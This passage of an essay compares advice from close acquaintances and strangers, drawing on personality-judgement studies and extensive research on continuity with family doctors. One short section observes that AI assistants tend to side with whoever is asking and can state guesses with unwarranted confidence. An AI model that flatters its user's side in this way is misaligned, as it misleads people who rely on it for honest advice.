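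In another experiment, 24 couples, married for an average of 14 years, tried to convey one of four possible meanings of phrases such as "What have you been up to?" Spouses did no better than strangers at guessing the meaning, within the margin of error, but speakers were more confident that their spouse had understood than that a stranger had. The friend could make the same mistake when the woman says she "can't go on like this", which in previous years meant that she needed a holiday.

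Listeners in the experiment could not ask what the speaker meant, and Savitsky and colleagues note that asking may be easier with a friend. All these studies were also fairly small, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit of closeness. For example, Swann and Gill's analysis of sexual history covered 46 couples. With a sample that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant, and they estimated the correlation between relationship length and accuracy at 0.24.

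Strangers can also be overconfident in their judgements. Gill, Swann and Silvera describe an earlier experiment in which students predicted the behaviour of their roommates, strangers they had interviewed and complete strangers, and were overconfident about all three.

### What acquaintances do get right

Swann and Gill's own data also provide good evidence in favour of friends. To test how accurate people would be if they knew only what students are generally like, they compared each person's predictions with the answers of a randomly chosen member of the opposite sex. On favourite activities, average agreement was 0.28, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 for real partners. On self-esteem, it was 0.49 compared with 0.59. So partners did know something particular about each other, but much more about activities than about self-esteem.

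Other research supports this. Funder and Colvin's *Friends and Strangers* (1988) found that close acquaintances agreed with each other and with the person they were judging much more than strangers did, though strangers also did better than chance. Biesanz and colleagues' *What do you learn about someone over time?* (2007) separated knowledge of what people are like in general from knowledge of how one person differs from the rest, and found that the second kind grows with acquaintance. An advisor needs that kind most if the woman is an exception.

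The largest body of evidence is in *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010), which combines other people's personality ratings of 44,178 people from 263 samples. Seeing someone more often made ratings somewhat more accurate, but substantial gains required intimacy. Intimacy helped most with traits that are hard to see from outside, such as emotional stability. Other people's ratings also predicted academic achievement and job performance considerably better than self-ratings did. This is stronger evidence than philosophical arguments can give that others notice things about us that we miss.

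None of this shows that getting to know someone well takes decades. *Agreement in personality trait ratings* (Sullivan and Chapdelaine, 2001) followed 131 people in small groups for six months. Agreement rose on two of seven traits in the first eight weeks and then leveled off. But general traits may be the wrong thing to measure, since a friend's most useful knowledge is often narrower. *On What It Means to Know Someone* (Gill and Swann, 2004) found that people are more accurate about what matters within their own relationship with someone. The friend may be a good judge of what the woman does after saying she is fine, even if a poor judge of how she behaves at the office.

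That skill may depend partly on the woman herself. In *A longitudinal study of the development of emotional deception detection*, DePaulo and colleagues filmed people showing real and faked reactions to film clips, then asked a new friend of each person to guess what that person really felt. Friends guessed better than they did with strangers, and close friends had improved by the sixth month. Most of the improvement came from a change in how the filmed person communicated rather than from the friend's sharper judgement. The woman's flat voice may be easy for her friend to read partly because she no longer disguises it with that friend. If so, even a perceptive stranger would have fewer cues to read.

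### What a stateless assistant shares with a stranger

A stateless assistant owes nothing to the woman's brother and has no old opinion of her to defend. She can also test its advice in a way that wouldn't work with a human advisor, who would remember what she had said before. She can describe the same facts in a new conversation as if she were her brother, and in another as if she were her father. If the advice changes with the narrator, the first answer depended more on how she told the story than on her situation.

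She may well find that it changes, because assistants tend to side with whoever is asking. An assistant may also have picked up common assumptions about what daughters owe their fathers from its training text, and its maker benefits if she comes back. So although it has no family ties, it is less independent than Simmel's judges were meant to be.

The case for the assistant is stronger on candour. People told Small that they chose someone to confide in because the person knew the subject or was available, and an assistant knows something about most subjects and is available at any hour. It also retains no memory of the conversation after it ends, though the company may keep a transcript. Persistent memory would remove some of this advantage, because the assistant might bring the matter up again.

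The assistant has the weakest claim to being free from overconfidence. It has no shared history to mislead it, but it can write "you clearly want to leave" after a single message, in the same assured tone it uses to state the boiling point of water. Giving it more information might not help. Swann and Gill cite studies in which clinicians became steadily more confident about their clients while their accuracy stayed low. Those clinicians were not their clients' friends, so having more information about someone can apparently inflate confidence even without friendship. Replacing the friend with an assistant that has years of the woman's messages would carry the same risk.

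### What the woman should take to a stranger

Someone who holds this position would advise the woman to talk to an outsider before talking to her family, and to include what she wouldn't say in front of her father. She might admit that she dreads the third day of every visit, or that she half hopes he will refuse her help. The outsider could then ask why she is considering full-time care at all, a question her friend may be too kind to ask and her brother has a reason to avoid.

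This is good advice, and a stateless assistant would be adequate for a first attempt. A counsellor who works with carers would be better for a second attempt, because she could hear the woman's voice and would know how similar arrangements had turned out for other families.

An outsider has less to offer on whether the woman will go through with it, which depends on how she differs from other people. She should ask her friend about that, but she should also ask what is different this winter. She has dropped the plan in all four of the previous winters, and by the same formula as before, that record alone makes the chance that she will drop it again

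$$\frac{4+1}{4+2} \approx 0.83$$

Her friend needs some reason beyond the last four years to be certain that she will still be in the office next summer.

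## Do patients who keep the same doctor do better?

Doctors provide more evidence about the value of a lasting relationship than any other kind of advisor, because their visits with patients are recorded. In several countries, researchers can link records of which doctor saw which patient to records of who later went into hospital or died. This lets them compare millions of people who have kept a family doctor with people who have a new one. There are no such records of whom people ask about their jobs and marriages, so researchers can't count whether those who took an old friend's advice fared better than those who asked a stranger.

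Some of a family doctor's work is normative advice, such as telling an 83-year-old man he should stop driving. But doctors also prescribe drugs, order tests and decide who sees a specialist, so patients who keep their doctor might live longer because of better prescriptions rather than better advice. Death rates also don't measure whether someone was right to leave a job. The studies test whether someone who has known a patient for years can look after them better, which is only part of what the woman wants from an advisor.

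### Counting visits and counting years

Most researchers measure how far a patient's visits are concentrated on one doctor. The studies that Engström and colleagues reviewed used three indices for this. If a patient makes *N* visits, and *nᵢ* of them are to doctor *i*, the indices are

$$\text{usual provider} = \frac{n_{\text{usual}}}{N}, \qquad \text{Bice–Boxerman} = \frac{\sum n_i^2 - N}{N(N-1)}, \qquad \text{Herfindahl} = \sum \left(\frac{n_i}{N}\right)^2$$

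The usual-provider index is the share of visits that go to the patient's main doctor. The Bice–Boxerman index is the chance that two different visits, picked at random, were to the same doctor. The Herfindahl index is similar but allows the same visit to be picked twice, which makes it slightly higher.

Suppose the woman's father sees his own doctor seven times, that doctor's practice partner twice and a locum once. His usual-provider index is 7/10, or 0.70. The squares of 7, 2 and 1 add up to 54, so his Bice–Boxerman index is (54 − 10)/90, or 0.49, and his Herfindahl index is 54/100, or 0.54. If he had seen three different doctors on the other three visits, the usual-provider index would still be 0.70, but the Bice–Boxerman index would fall to 0.47.

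None of these indices measures how well a doctor knows the patient. A patient who saw one doctor ten times in a single winter and never again would score a perfect 1. Someone whose doctor of twenty years was on leave for half the period might score 0.5.

### Four and a half million Norwegians

Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues (2021), in *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality*, instead measured continuity by how many years patients had kept the same doctor. Nearly everyone in Norway has had a named family doctor since 2001, and can change doctors twice a year. The researchers looked up how long each of 4,552,978 people had been with their doctor at the start of 2018, then checked who died that year, who went into hospital as an emergency, and who used the out-of-hours service that covers nights and weekends.

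The results are *odds ratios*. An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group by the odds in another, so a figure below 1 means the event is less likely in the first group. In this table, the second group is always people who had had their doctor for one year.

| Years with the same doctor | Death, unadjusted | Death, adjusted | Emergency admission, adjusted | Out-of-hours care, adjusted |
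|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 4–5 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 6–10 | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 11–15 | 1.66 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| More than 15 | 4.03 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

About 7.2 in every 1,000 patients in the one-year group died during 2018. An odds ratio of 0.75 corresponds to about 5.4 in every 1,000. If keeping the same doctor caused the whole difference, that would be an impressive result for something that involves no new drug or equipment.

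But before adjustment, patients who had kept their doctor for more than 15 years had about four times the odds of dying. The main reason is age. Nobody under 15 can have had the same doctor for more than 15 years, and the average age in that group was 56, compared with 35 in the one-year group. (The plain counts of deaths give an odds ratio of about 2.0. The figure of 4.03 comes from a statistical model that groups patients by doctor.)

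Sandvik and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, education, country of birth, how urban the area was, how often the patient saw the doctor, and a score based on serious diseases that hospitals and specialists had recorded in the previous three years. They also adjusted for characteristics of the doctor, such as age and number of patients. Together these adjustments divided the odds ratio for death by 5.4. If the correct divisor were 4, there would be no association. An error that large is unlikely, because age accounts for most of the adjustment and the researchers had good data on it. But a smaller error in the same direction would still exaggerate the benefit. The disease score leaves out psychiatric conditions, and the adjustments did not cover smoking, income or living alone.

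The choice of patients may also have favoured long relationships. The researchers left out 748,058 people who changed doctor during 2018. Anyone who changed doctor in October had survived until October, so this removed survivors from the comparison, probably more of them from the groups with newer doctors. If a fifth of recent patients and a tenth of long-standing ones changed doctor, evenly over the year, the exclusion would produce an odds ratio for death of about 0.94 even if continuity had no effect. There is also a bias in the other direction, because people in nursing homes stay on their old doctor's list although someone else now treats them. Some very frail patients therefore appear to have long relationships that have in fact ended.

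### Whether the gradient shows a cause

Sandvik and colleagues argue that the associations are causal because they grow steadily with the length of the relationship. Researchers call this a *dose–response* pattern, since a drug that works usually works better, up to a point, at a higher dose. But people who are still with the same doctor after 15 years have not moved house, fallen out with the doctor or drifted away, and they may be healthier for other reasons, which could also produce this pattern.

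A made-up example shows how this could produce the same pattern. Suppose that half of all new patients lead settled lives and half do not. Each year, 5 percent of the settled ones and 20 percent of the others change doctor. Settled people have a 1 percent chance of dying in a given year and the others have a 2 percent chance, whoever their doctor is. Among patients who have stayed for *t* years, the unsettled share is

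$$u_t = \frac{0.80^t}{0.80^t + 0.95^t}$$

and the death rate is 1 + *u*ₜ percent. That comes to 1.46 percent after one year, 1.30 percent after five and 1.07 percent after fifteen. The odds ratio for fifteen years compared with one is 0.73, with a smooth gradient in between, although no doctor in the example has helped anybody.

A twofold difference in death rates is large, and it remained after adjusting for age, illness and education, so this kind of sorting probably does not explain the whole Norwegian result. It could explain part of it, but the gradient cannot show how much.

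*Patients who do not receive continuity of care from their general practitioner* gives direct evidence that patients sort themselves in this way. Sweeney and Pereira Gray searched one English doctor's list of 1,793 patients and found 110 who had seen somebody else four times in a row. They matched each one by age and sex with a patient on the same list who had not. Eighteen of the 110 had a recorded diagnosis of depression, compared with five of the matched patients. The records noted marital problems for 25 of the 110 and three of the matched patients, and violence in the household for ten and one. The patients without continuity were also poorer and missed more appointments, and doctors had recorded a "difficult" consultation for 37 of them, compared with three of the matched patients. The study covered one practice more than thirty years ago, and the doctor was one of the two researchers.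 But several of these troubles could shorten a life, and hardly any of them would appear in a score based on hospital diagnoses.

This problem is called *confounding*, where something else affects both whether patients keep their doctor and how they fare. Details of the Norwegian gradient fit it rather well. After the first two or three years, the largest drop in the odds of death is between patients who had kept their doctor for 11–15 years and those who had done so for more than 15. The average age also jumps from 39 to 56 between these groups, so this comparison depends most on the statistical adjustment. Sandvik and colleagues cite a survey of 133 Norwegian doctors in which building up extensive knowledge of a patient took at least a year, and often five. If that knowledge were the main cause, we would expect most of the benefit by about the fifth year. By then, more than half of the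 eventual reduction in emergency admissions had appeared, but only 10 of the eventual 25 percentage points of the reduction in the odds of death. Doctors may keep learning useful things for much longer than five years, or the sorting of patients into those who stay and those who leave may continue.

The gradient is also missing from some other data. Sandvik and colleagues mention a survey of 8,068 older Americans in which longer relationships were associated with fewer hospital admissions and lower costs, but after adjustment, the survey's researchers found no steady improvement as relationships lengthened.

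### When illness breaks the relationship

Poor health may also cause the loss of continuity instead of resulting from it, a problem called *reverse causation*. Suppose the woman's father falls again and she moves him to her own town, where he gets a new doctor and dies the following spring. A register would show that he died after knowing his doctor for less than a year, though his frailty had caused both the move and the death. Sandvik and colleagues recorded the length of the relationship before the year of the deaths, but that does not prevent the problem.

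Indices based on visits are more prone to the problem, because someone who is suddenly ill sees whichever doctor is free. Two Norwegian studies of people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung disease that often worsens, suggest how much this can matter. In *Continuity of care and mortality for patients with chronic disease*, Pahlavanyali, Hetlevik and colleagues (2023) counted visits to hospital clinics and specialists as visits to other providers. Over two years, about 7 percent of patients who saw only their family doctor about the disease died, compared with 21 percent of those who made less than about a third of their visits to that doctor. After adjustment, the second group's risk of dying at any given time was 2.63 times as high (the *hazard ratio*). But doctors send their sickest lung patients to hospital clinics, which automatically lowers those patients' index.

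*Continuity and breaches in GP care and their associations with mortality* (Pahlavanyali, Hetlevik and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same group, counted only primary care visits and found a hazard ratio of 1.47 for lung patients with the lowest continuity. The two studies divided patients at different points on the index, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the drop would be expected if hospital visits had partly reflected severe illness. Continuity made no clear difference for people with asthma, who were much younger. In a group that combined the chronic conditions, patients with the very lowest continuity did not have the highest death rate. The researchers suggest that some of them were regularly seeing one other doctor, who had in effect become their usual doctor.

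That study also included 61,129 patients who had changed their named doctor during the four years in which the researchers measured continuity. Those who saw their current doctor for most visits had a lower death rate, much like patients who had kept the same doctor. Some of these relationships were quite new, which counts against the idea that the benefit comes from decades of acquaintance. The result fits better with a benefit from having one person in charge at any given time, or with healthier patients needing fewer urgent visits to someone else.

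Hetlevik, Holmås and Monstad (2021), in *Continuity of care, measurement and association with hospital admission and mortality*, found a clever way round the problem. They scored each patient by how often the *other* patients on the same doctor's list saw that doctor. In their example, three patients share a doctor. One saw the doctor on 8 of 10 visits, the second on 3 of 7 and the third on 12 of 12. The first patient's score is then

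$$\frac{3+12}{7+12} \approx 0.79$$

The patient's score reflects what her doctor's practice offers. It leaves out her own visits, so a sudden illness that sends her to an unfamiliar doctor cannot lower it.

Hetlevik and colleagues applied both measures to 757,873 Norwegians aged 60 to 90. A rise of 0.2 in continuity on the ordinary usual-provider index was associated with 8.3 percent fewer deaths the following year. With the new measure, the difference in deaths disappeared. The estimate was an increase of 0.2 percent, precise enough to rule out a decrease of more than about 2 percent. Emergency admissions were still lower with the new measure, but the reduction shrank from 5.8 percent to 1.6 percent.

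These results are strong evidence that the ordinary index exaggerates the effect of continuity. A patient whose doctor sees other patients regularly will usually see that doctor regularly too, so if continuity cut deaths by 8 percent, a good part of the reduction should have shown up in the new measure. Hetlevik and colleagues point out, however, that doctors who offer more continuity may attract patients with chronic diseases, whose higher death rate could hide a benefit. The link between continuity and fewer emergency admissions was clearest among people with the least education. They suggest that better-educated patients may be able to secure continuity even in a practice that offers little of it.

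The choice of measure can reverse the result. Geroldinger, Sauter and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality and continuity of care*, followed 51,717 Austrians who took drugs for diabetes. Patients with higher continuity were more likely to die when the researchers counted visits to every kind of doctor, but there was no association when they counted only visits to general practitioners. One possible reason is that a person with diabetes who sees eye and kidney specialists has low continuity on the broader count but may be getting better care.

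### What the reviews add up to

Engström and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of ordinary family practice, covering more than 15 million patients. They concluded that higher continuity probably reduces early deaths and hospital admissions by 10 to 15 percent each, and emergency department visits by 10 to 20 percent. In 16 of the 18 studies, patients with more continuity did better. The reviewers rated their certainty as moderate, one level below the top, because of the risk of confounding. All 18 studies were observational, meaning the researchers recorded what happened to patients without deciding who would keep a doctor.

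The conclusion about deaths is based on fewer people than those totals suggest. Only four of the studies measured deaths, and they covered 5.64 million people. Sandvik and colleagues studied 4.55 million of them and Hetlevik and colleagues 0.76 million, together 94 percent. Both teams looked at deaths in Norway in 2018, so they must have counted many of the same people. The review reports the 8.3 percent reduction that Hetlevik and colleagues found, but not that it disappeared under the other measure. The remaining two studies, from France and the Netherlands, also found fewer deaths with more continuity, although the Dutch study had only 1,712 participants and its result was barely statistically significant.

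Other reviews have reached similar conclusions. *Does continuity care improve patient outcomes* found benefits, though only one of its 18 studies was a randomised trial. More recently, *Primary Health Care Services and Continuity of Care* reported lower mortality among older people receiving help at home who kept seeing their usual doctor. Agreement among so many studies rules out chance but is much weaker evidence against confounding, because sick and unsettled people may be more likely to lose their doctors in every country.

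*Effects of continuity of care on health outcomes among patients with diabetes*, a review that also covers high blood pressure, found that continuity was strongly associated with fewer deaths and complications but had hardly any effect on indicators of health. If patients lived longer because a familiar doctor managed their disease better, we would expect these indicators to improve too, so the weak effect makes confounding look more likely. *Interpersonal continuity of care and care outcomes* (Saultz and Lochner, 2005) lists a Finnish study of 260 people with type 2 diabetes in which those who kept the same provider reported greater well-being but had worse blood sugar control. A familiar doctor may still help in ways that blood tests don't detect, for instance by noticing sooner that a patient looks unwell.

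### Letting chance decide who keeps a doctor

A randomised trial avoids both confounding and reverse causation because chance decides who gets continuity, so both groups have roughly equal numbers of settled and unsettled people. Wasson and colleagues published such a trial in 1984, with 776 men aged 55 and over at a US Veterans Administration clinic. One group repeatedly saw the same practitioner and the other did not. Over 18 months, the figure for emergency admissions was 20 percent with continuity and 39 percent without. The average hospital stay was 15.5 days with continuity and 25.5 without, and men in the continuity group also spent fewer days in intensive care. They thought their practitioners were more knowledgeable and more thorough.

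Saultz and Lochner rate this trial among the strongest studies in their review, and it is the best single piece of evidence that continuity itself has an effect. The difference is much larger than the 10 to 15 percent in the observational studies, perhaps because the two groups differed more in continuity than patients ordinarily do. A first trial with a striking result also often overstates the effect. The benefit appeared within a year and a half, which suggests that these men did not need a doctor who had known them for decades. In the early 1980s, a new doctor probably worked from paper notes, so men without continuity may have lost information as well as a relationship.

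Saultz and Lochner describe several smaller trials with children, which had mixed results. Becker and colleagues assigned 125 children from low-income families either to a clinic with continuity or to a walk-in clinic. Mothers at the continuity clinic were more likely to tell the doctor about a child's behavioural problems, but their children were no more likely to have had their vaccinations. Another trial, with 220 infants of teenage mothers, found no difference in whether families gave antibiotics as prescribed. Neither team measured how much continuity the children received. Even so, the mothers' greater openness conflicts with the idea that people speak most freely to someone they will not see again.

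Two more recent schemes did not increase continuity, so their results don't count against long relationships. Groot, Schers and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising personal continuity for older patients in general practice*, gave 32 Dutch practices a set of 34 measures, such as booking patients with their regular doctor and pairing up part-time doctors, with start dates assigned at random. Patients' ratings of how well their doctor knew them barely changed, partly because the practices were overworked and the Covid-19 pandemic had begun. In 2014, Britain tried giving patients aged 75 and over a named doctor. According to Sandvik and colleagues, an evaluation after two years found no improvement in continuity and no fall in emergency admissions. These results show that assigning patients a named doctor is not enough to create lasting relationships, and no experiment could easily keep people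 with one doctor for fifteen years.

Pregnancy is easier to study because it lasts only months. Cochrane's *Are midwife continuity of care models versus other models of care*, a 2024 update of an earlier review, combines 17 randomised trials involving 18,533 women. Some had the same midwife or small team of midwives through pregnancy, birth and the first weeks with the baby, and the rest had other kinds of care. Continuity probably raised the share of births without surgery or instruments from 66 to 70 percent. It probably also lowered caesarean sections from 16 to 15 percent and births with forceps or suction from 14 to 13 percent. Women with continuity generally described a better experience. The reviewers could not tell whether continuity affected how many babies died.

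*Value based maternal and newborn care requires alignment of adequate resources* cites an earlier edition's finding that continuity reduced premature births by 24 percent. The update estimated a 5 percent reduction, with a margin of error from a 22 percent reduction to a 16 percent increase, and 6 percent of births were premature with either kind of care. The modest benefits that remain may not all come from familiarity. Midwives who work in this way may also be slower to intervene in a birth than the staff who would otherwise have been in charge, which could benefit a woman even if she had only met her midwife that day.

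## What is lost when the doctor changes but the records stay

Suppose the doctor who has looked after the woman's father for fifteen years retires in January. A younger doctor at the same practice inherits the father's complete file, with every diagnosis, blood test and prescription and a note about the fall in October. The father keeps informational continuity but loses relational continuity. If patients like him do worse after such a change, the old doctor had something that never went into the file, but if they do just as well, a good file can replace most of what the old doctor knew.

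Doctors usually retire, move away or change jobs for reasons unrelated to any particular patient. Their departures are therefore *natural experiments*, events outside people's control that sort them into groups almost at random. Studying these departures avoids the main weakness of the Norwegian mortality results, because being settled and healthy doesn't help a patient keep a doctor who is leaving.

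### Comparing two changes

Most studies of departing doctors use a method called *difference-in-differences*. Some invented figures show how it works. Patients whose doctor leaves use 8.0 units of care in the year before and 8.6 in the year after. Patients whose doctor stays go from 7.5 to 7.8 over the same period. The estimated effect of losing the doctor is the extra rise among those who lost one:

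$$(8.6 - 8.0) - (7.8 - 7.5) = 0.3$$

Comparing each group with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between them, such as one group being older. Subtracting the other patients' rise removes the effect of anything that affected everybody, such as a bad flu season. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if no doctor had left. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

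### Doctors sent to war

The US military employs doctors who treat soldiers' families at home and are sent abroad when a unit needs them. In *The Value of Specific Knowledge* (2023; published in *Management Science* in 2025), Schwab followed 14,992 patients whose primary care provider, usually a family doctor, went to Iraq, Afghanistan or a nearby country for at least six months. The patients were adult relatives of serving soldiers, with an average age of 31, and nine in ten were women. They generally kept the same clinic, insurance and electronic record. The military does not choose which doctors to send based on how well their patients are doing, and the doctors who went had been practising much like those who stayed.

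Patients who lost their doctor used 3 to 5 percent more care than the 505,204 patients whose doctors never deployed. Schwab measured care in relative value units, which reflect the work and overhead that go into a medical service and determine what most American doctors can bill. Specialists accounted for about 45 percent of the increase, the largest share. Schwab detected no benefit from the extra care. Patients who lost their doctor were neither more nor less likely to visit an emergency department or go into hospital, and their scores for serious illness did not change. By the third year, the increase was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, though fewer patients remained in the data by then.

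Earlier drafts reported much larger effects. *You Had Me At Hello*, an early paper on military deployments, reported a 35 percent rise in the use of specialists and a 50 percent rise in hospital admissions. Schwab (2022), in *The Value of Specific Information*, still reported a 12 percent rise in costs.

About a third of the patients had not seen their assigned doctor in the two years before the deployment, and their use of care did not rise when that doctor left. If the increase among the other patients came from upheaval at the clinic, or from strain at home because soldiers from the same base had also gone abroad, these patients should have shown it too. However, they were probably healthier than the rest, so they may have needed a doctor less. The table converts Schwab's estimates for several groups into percentages.

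| Patients | Change in care used | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the doctor in two years | −0.9% | −4.3% to 2.7% |
| Had seen the doctor in those two years | 4.8% | 2.2% to 7.5% |
| Last visit within six months | 5.9% | 2.0% to 9.9% |
| Last visit more than a year earlier | 3.8% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
| With the doctor for up to 2¼ years | 6.0% | 2.5% to 9.6% |
| With the doctor for three to five years | 8.0% | 2.6% to 13.7% |
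| Heaviest users of care the year before | 10.7% | 5.9% to 15.8% |
| With diabetes | 22.1% | 9.0% to 36.9% |

The effect was largest for people with complicated conditions, who need someone to keep track of several treatments. The length of the relationship made no clear difference, at least between two years and five. That fits the idea that a doctor learns most of what is useful fairly early, but it cannot show what is lost when a relationship of twenty years ends.

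The new doctors also referred patients more often to kinds of specialist the patients had not recently seen. These visits rose by 21 percent in obstetrics and gynaecology and by 13 percent in general medical fields such as neurology, but did not rise in orthopaedics or surgery, where a scan often provides the diagnosis. Schwab had expected this pattern if the old doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most when a diagnosis was uncertain. He had also expected a rise in mental health visits, because knowing the patient should help a great deal there. He did not find one, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable increase.

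Some deployments sent patients to private-sector doctors, who were outside the military's shared electronic record. The increase in care among these patients was about 8.5 percentage points larger than the 3 percent increase among those who stayed in military clinics. If that is right, losing the record had a larger effect than losing the doctor. But the margin of error runs from just below zero to about 18 points, and these patients had also changed practice.

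### Swedish doctors who moved on

*Left by a Trusted Physician and Colleague* (Ellegård, Kjellsson and Monsees, 2025) studied 21,737 patients of 323 doctors who left group practices in southern Sweden between 2009 and 2015. The patients were 64 years old on average and had been seeing a doctor about three times a year, with 74 percent of those visits to the doctor who later left. All doctors in a Swedish practice can open the same electronic records, and the practice has to organise a replacement, so patients do not have to look for one.

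When a doctor leaves, that doctor's patients lose someone they know, and everyone at the practice waits longer because the remaining staff are busier. The departing doctors studied by Ellegård and colleagues made up less than a tenth of their practices' doctors but did almost a fifth of the work. The researchers used two comparison groups to separate the two effects. The first was patients at practices that no doctor had left. The second was patients at the departing doctor's practice who had never seen that doctor, so they were affected by the extra workload without losing a relationship.

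Compared with patients at other practices, those who lost their doctor had 15 percent fewer phone calls with a doctor and about 5 percent more visits to nurses. Those with chronic conditions saw specialists 3.5 percent more often. Most of these differences disappeared when the patients were compared with others at the same practice, so the workload had probably caused them. Only the drop in phone calls remained, at about 10 percent, but the statistical evidence for it was weak. Losing the doctor made no clear difference to specialist visits, prescriptions, cancer diagnoses or emergency admissions, although the margin of error for emergency admissions allows a rise of up to 6 percent.

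### How both results could be right

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Schwab estimated a 3.3 percent rise in specialist visits, with a 95 percent range of about 0.9 to 5.6. The Swedish comparison within practices estimated a 0.8 percent fall, with a range from a 4.3 percent fall to a 2.7 percent rise. A true rise of 2 percent would fit both results. Ellegård and colleagues also counted visits without measuring what doctors did in them, so they would have missed any extra tests.

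Swedish patients also had less to lose when their doctor left. They had made a quarter of their visits to other doctors, so a colleague had often met them already, and nurses handled much of their routine care. Patients in the comparison groups lost continuity too. At practices no doctor had left, the share of visits to the patient's most-seen doctor fell about 15 percentage points from 73 percent. Among patients whose doctor left, it fell about 10 points more. The study therefore compares people who lost a fair amount of continuity with people who lost somewhat more and also lost a particular doctor.

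Referral rules also differ. Military patients need their primary care provider's approval to see a specialist, so a new doctor's uncertainty leads directly to a referral. Swedish patients can see specialists without a referral.

The patients' health does not explain the difference, however. If losing a doctor's knowledge of the patient mainly harms people with complicated conditions, it should have harmed the 64-year-old Swedes more than Americans half their age. The Swedish result is therefore good evidence that a practice can organise its care so that even patients with a regular doctor lose little when that doctor leaves. To do this, the practice needs both a shared file and colleagues who have met the patient before.

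### When patients lose the practice as well

Effects tend to be larger where patients have to find a new practice. I.M. Matters' *Losing a primary care physician led to more use of specialty, urgent* (2020) reports a study by Sabety and colleagues, who compared 169,870 patients whose doctor had left with 189,600 whose doctor had not. The patients were in Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Those who lost a doctor made 18.4 percent fewer primary care visits and 6.2 percent more specialist visits. According to Ellegård and colleagues, the changes were smaller among patients of group practices.

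In *Disruptions in Primary Care*, Monsees and Westphal (2024) followed 383,502 patients in Germany, where most family doctors work alone, after their doctor had given up practice. The patients became about 5 percent less likely to see a family doctor in any given quarter, and fewer of them had a recorded diagnosis of heart failure or diabetes, probably because they had fewer check-ups. Deaths did not rise. Most patients found a new doctor quickly, but *The Effects of Resigning GPs on Patient Healthcare Utilization* reports that the new doctors then had about 7 percent more patients. In Switzerland, patients whose practice closed moved from family doctors to specialists, and there was no detectable rise in hospital admissions or deaths.

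These results show what happens when people lose a doctor, a familiar waiting room and perhaps several months of care at the same time. They are weaker evidence on whether a file can replace a relationship.

A better comparison comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which treats former members of the US armed forces. Between 2010 and 2012, about 9 percent of patients in a national sample lost their primary care provider but stayed in the system. Of these, 68 percent rated their personal doctor positively, compared with 75 percent of those who kept theirs. Patients who had seen their old provider most consistently were the most affected. But the quality of treatment hardly changed. The difference was less than one percentage point on nine of eleven measures, and the clearest decline was in the share of patients with controlled blood pressure, from about 80 to 79 percent.

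### What a new doctor may notice

A change of doctor can also bring benefits. When a Danish family doctor closes a practice, the authorities guarantee every patient a new doctor, and records transfer automatically unless the patient objects. *Discontinuity in Care* (Simonsen, Skipper and colleagues, 2019) found that patients were 30 to 60 percent more likely to start treatment for high blood pressure, high cholesterol or diabetes after the change, or 25 to 100 more people per 10,000 who changed doctor. Aarhus University's *Getting a new physician could be good for your health* describes the published study, which covered 877,547 patients, and attributes the increase to "fresh eyes". A doctor who has seen the same patient for decades may stop looking for new problems.

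Simonsen and colleagues estimated each doctor's usual style from the years before the closure, because the new doctors were younger on average and might have treated all their patients more actively. The number of patients taking cholesterol drugs rose by 24 percent. Only about 4 percentage points of that came from the new doctor's style, and the other 20 came from the change of doctor. The change also accounted for a 5 to 10 percent rise in emergency care over the first two years. More patients taking cholesterol drugs does not necessarily mean fewer heart attacks, and doctors about to retire may have been leaving some decisions to their successors. The researchers do not advise people to switch doctors.

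The German patients, by contrast, received fewer diagnoses after the change. A new doctor can notice something only if the patient turns up and the doctor has time to look. In *Left by a Trusted Physician and Colleague*, the Swedish researchers suggest that they found neither effect because their patients had regularly seen several doctors before the departure, so seeing a new one was not unusual. Who the new doctor is also matters. In *Primary Care Physician Practice Styles and Patient Care*, Fadlon and Van Parys (2020) used doctors' departures from Medicare to show that differences between doctors affect patients' spending, diagnoses and quality of care for several years.

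Freget compared Danish women whose family doctor's practice closed in the nine months after conception with those whose practice closed in the nine months before. Closures during pregnancy led to somewhat more babies who were small for their gestational age, and the effect on birth weight was greatest for closures in the last three months. Losing an advisor halfway through a difficult period may be worse than starting that period with a new one.

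Evidence on cancer suggests that a doctor's familiarity with a patient might slow diagnosis at one stage and speed it at another. *Patient–doctor continuity and diagnosis of cancer* (Ridd, Santos Ferreira and colleagues, 2015) examined the records of 18,492 English patients with breast, bowel or lung cancer. Patients with bowel or lung cancer who had previously seen more of the doctor who first recorded a relevant symptom waited slightly longer for a diagnosis, perhaps because the doctor put the new complaint down to an old problem or to the patient's personality. Those who kept seeing the same doctor after reporting the symptom got a diagnosis sooner, by up to 14 days for bowel cancer and 18 for lung cancer.

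These differences are small, given that half of the bowel cancer patients waited 80 days or more and half of the lung cancer patients 104 or more. Staying with one doctor may also help less than it appears to, because a patient whose diagnosis takes longer has more time to see other doctors, which lowers continuity. Even so, Ridd and colleagues sensibly advise doctors to take care not to dismiss symptoms in people they know well, and to follow up low-risk symptoms personally.

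### What the old doctor had

Engström and colleagues draw on a review by Sidaway-Lee and colleagues of why keeping the same doctor might help. Patients may come to trust the doctor and follow treatment more closely. The doctor learns more about the patient and may feel more responsible for what happens. These explanations lead to different predictions about what is lost when the doctor leaves but the records stay.

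If patients followed treatment less faithfully under a new doctor, fewer of them would collect their prescriptions. In Sweden, about 72 percent of patients were taking a drug for a chronic condition, and losing their doctor did not change that figure by more than about a percentage point. The slight decline in blood pressure control among American veterans also suggests that any effect on how faithfully patients follow treatment is small.

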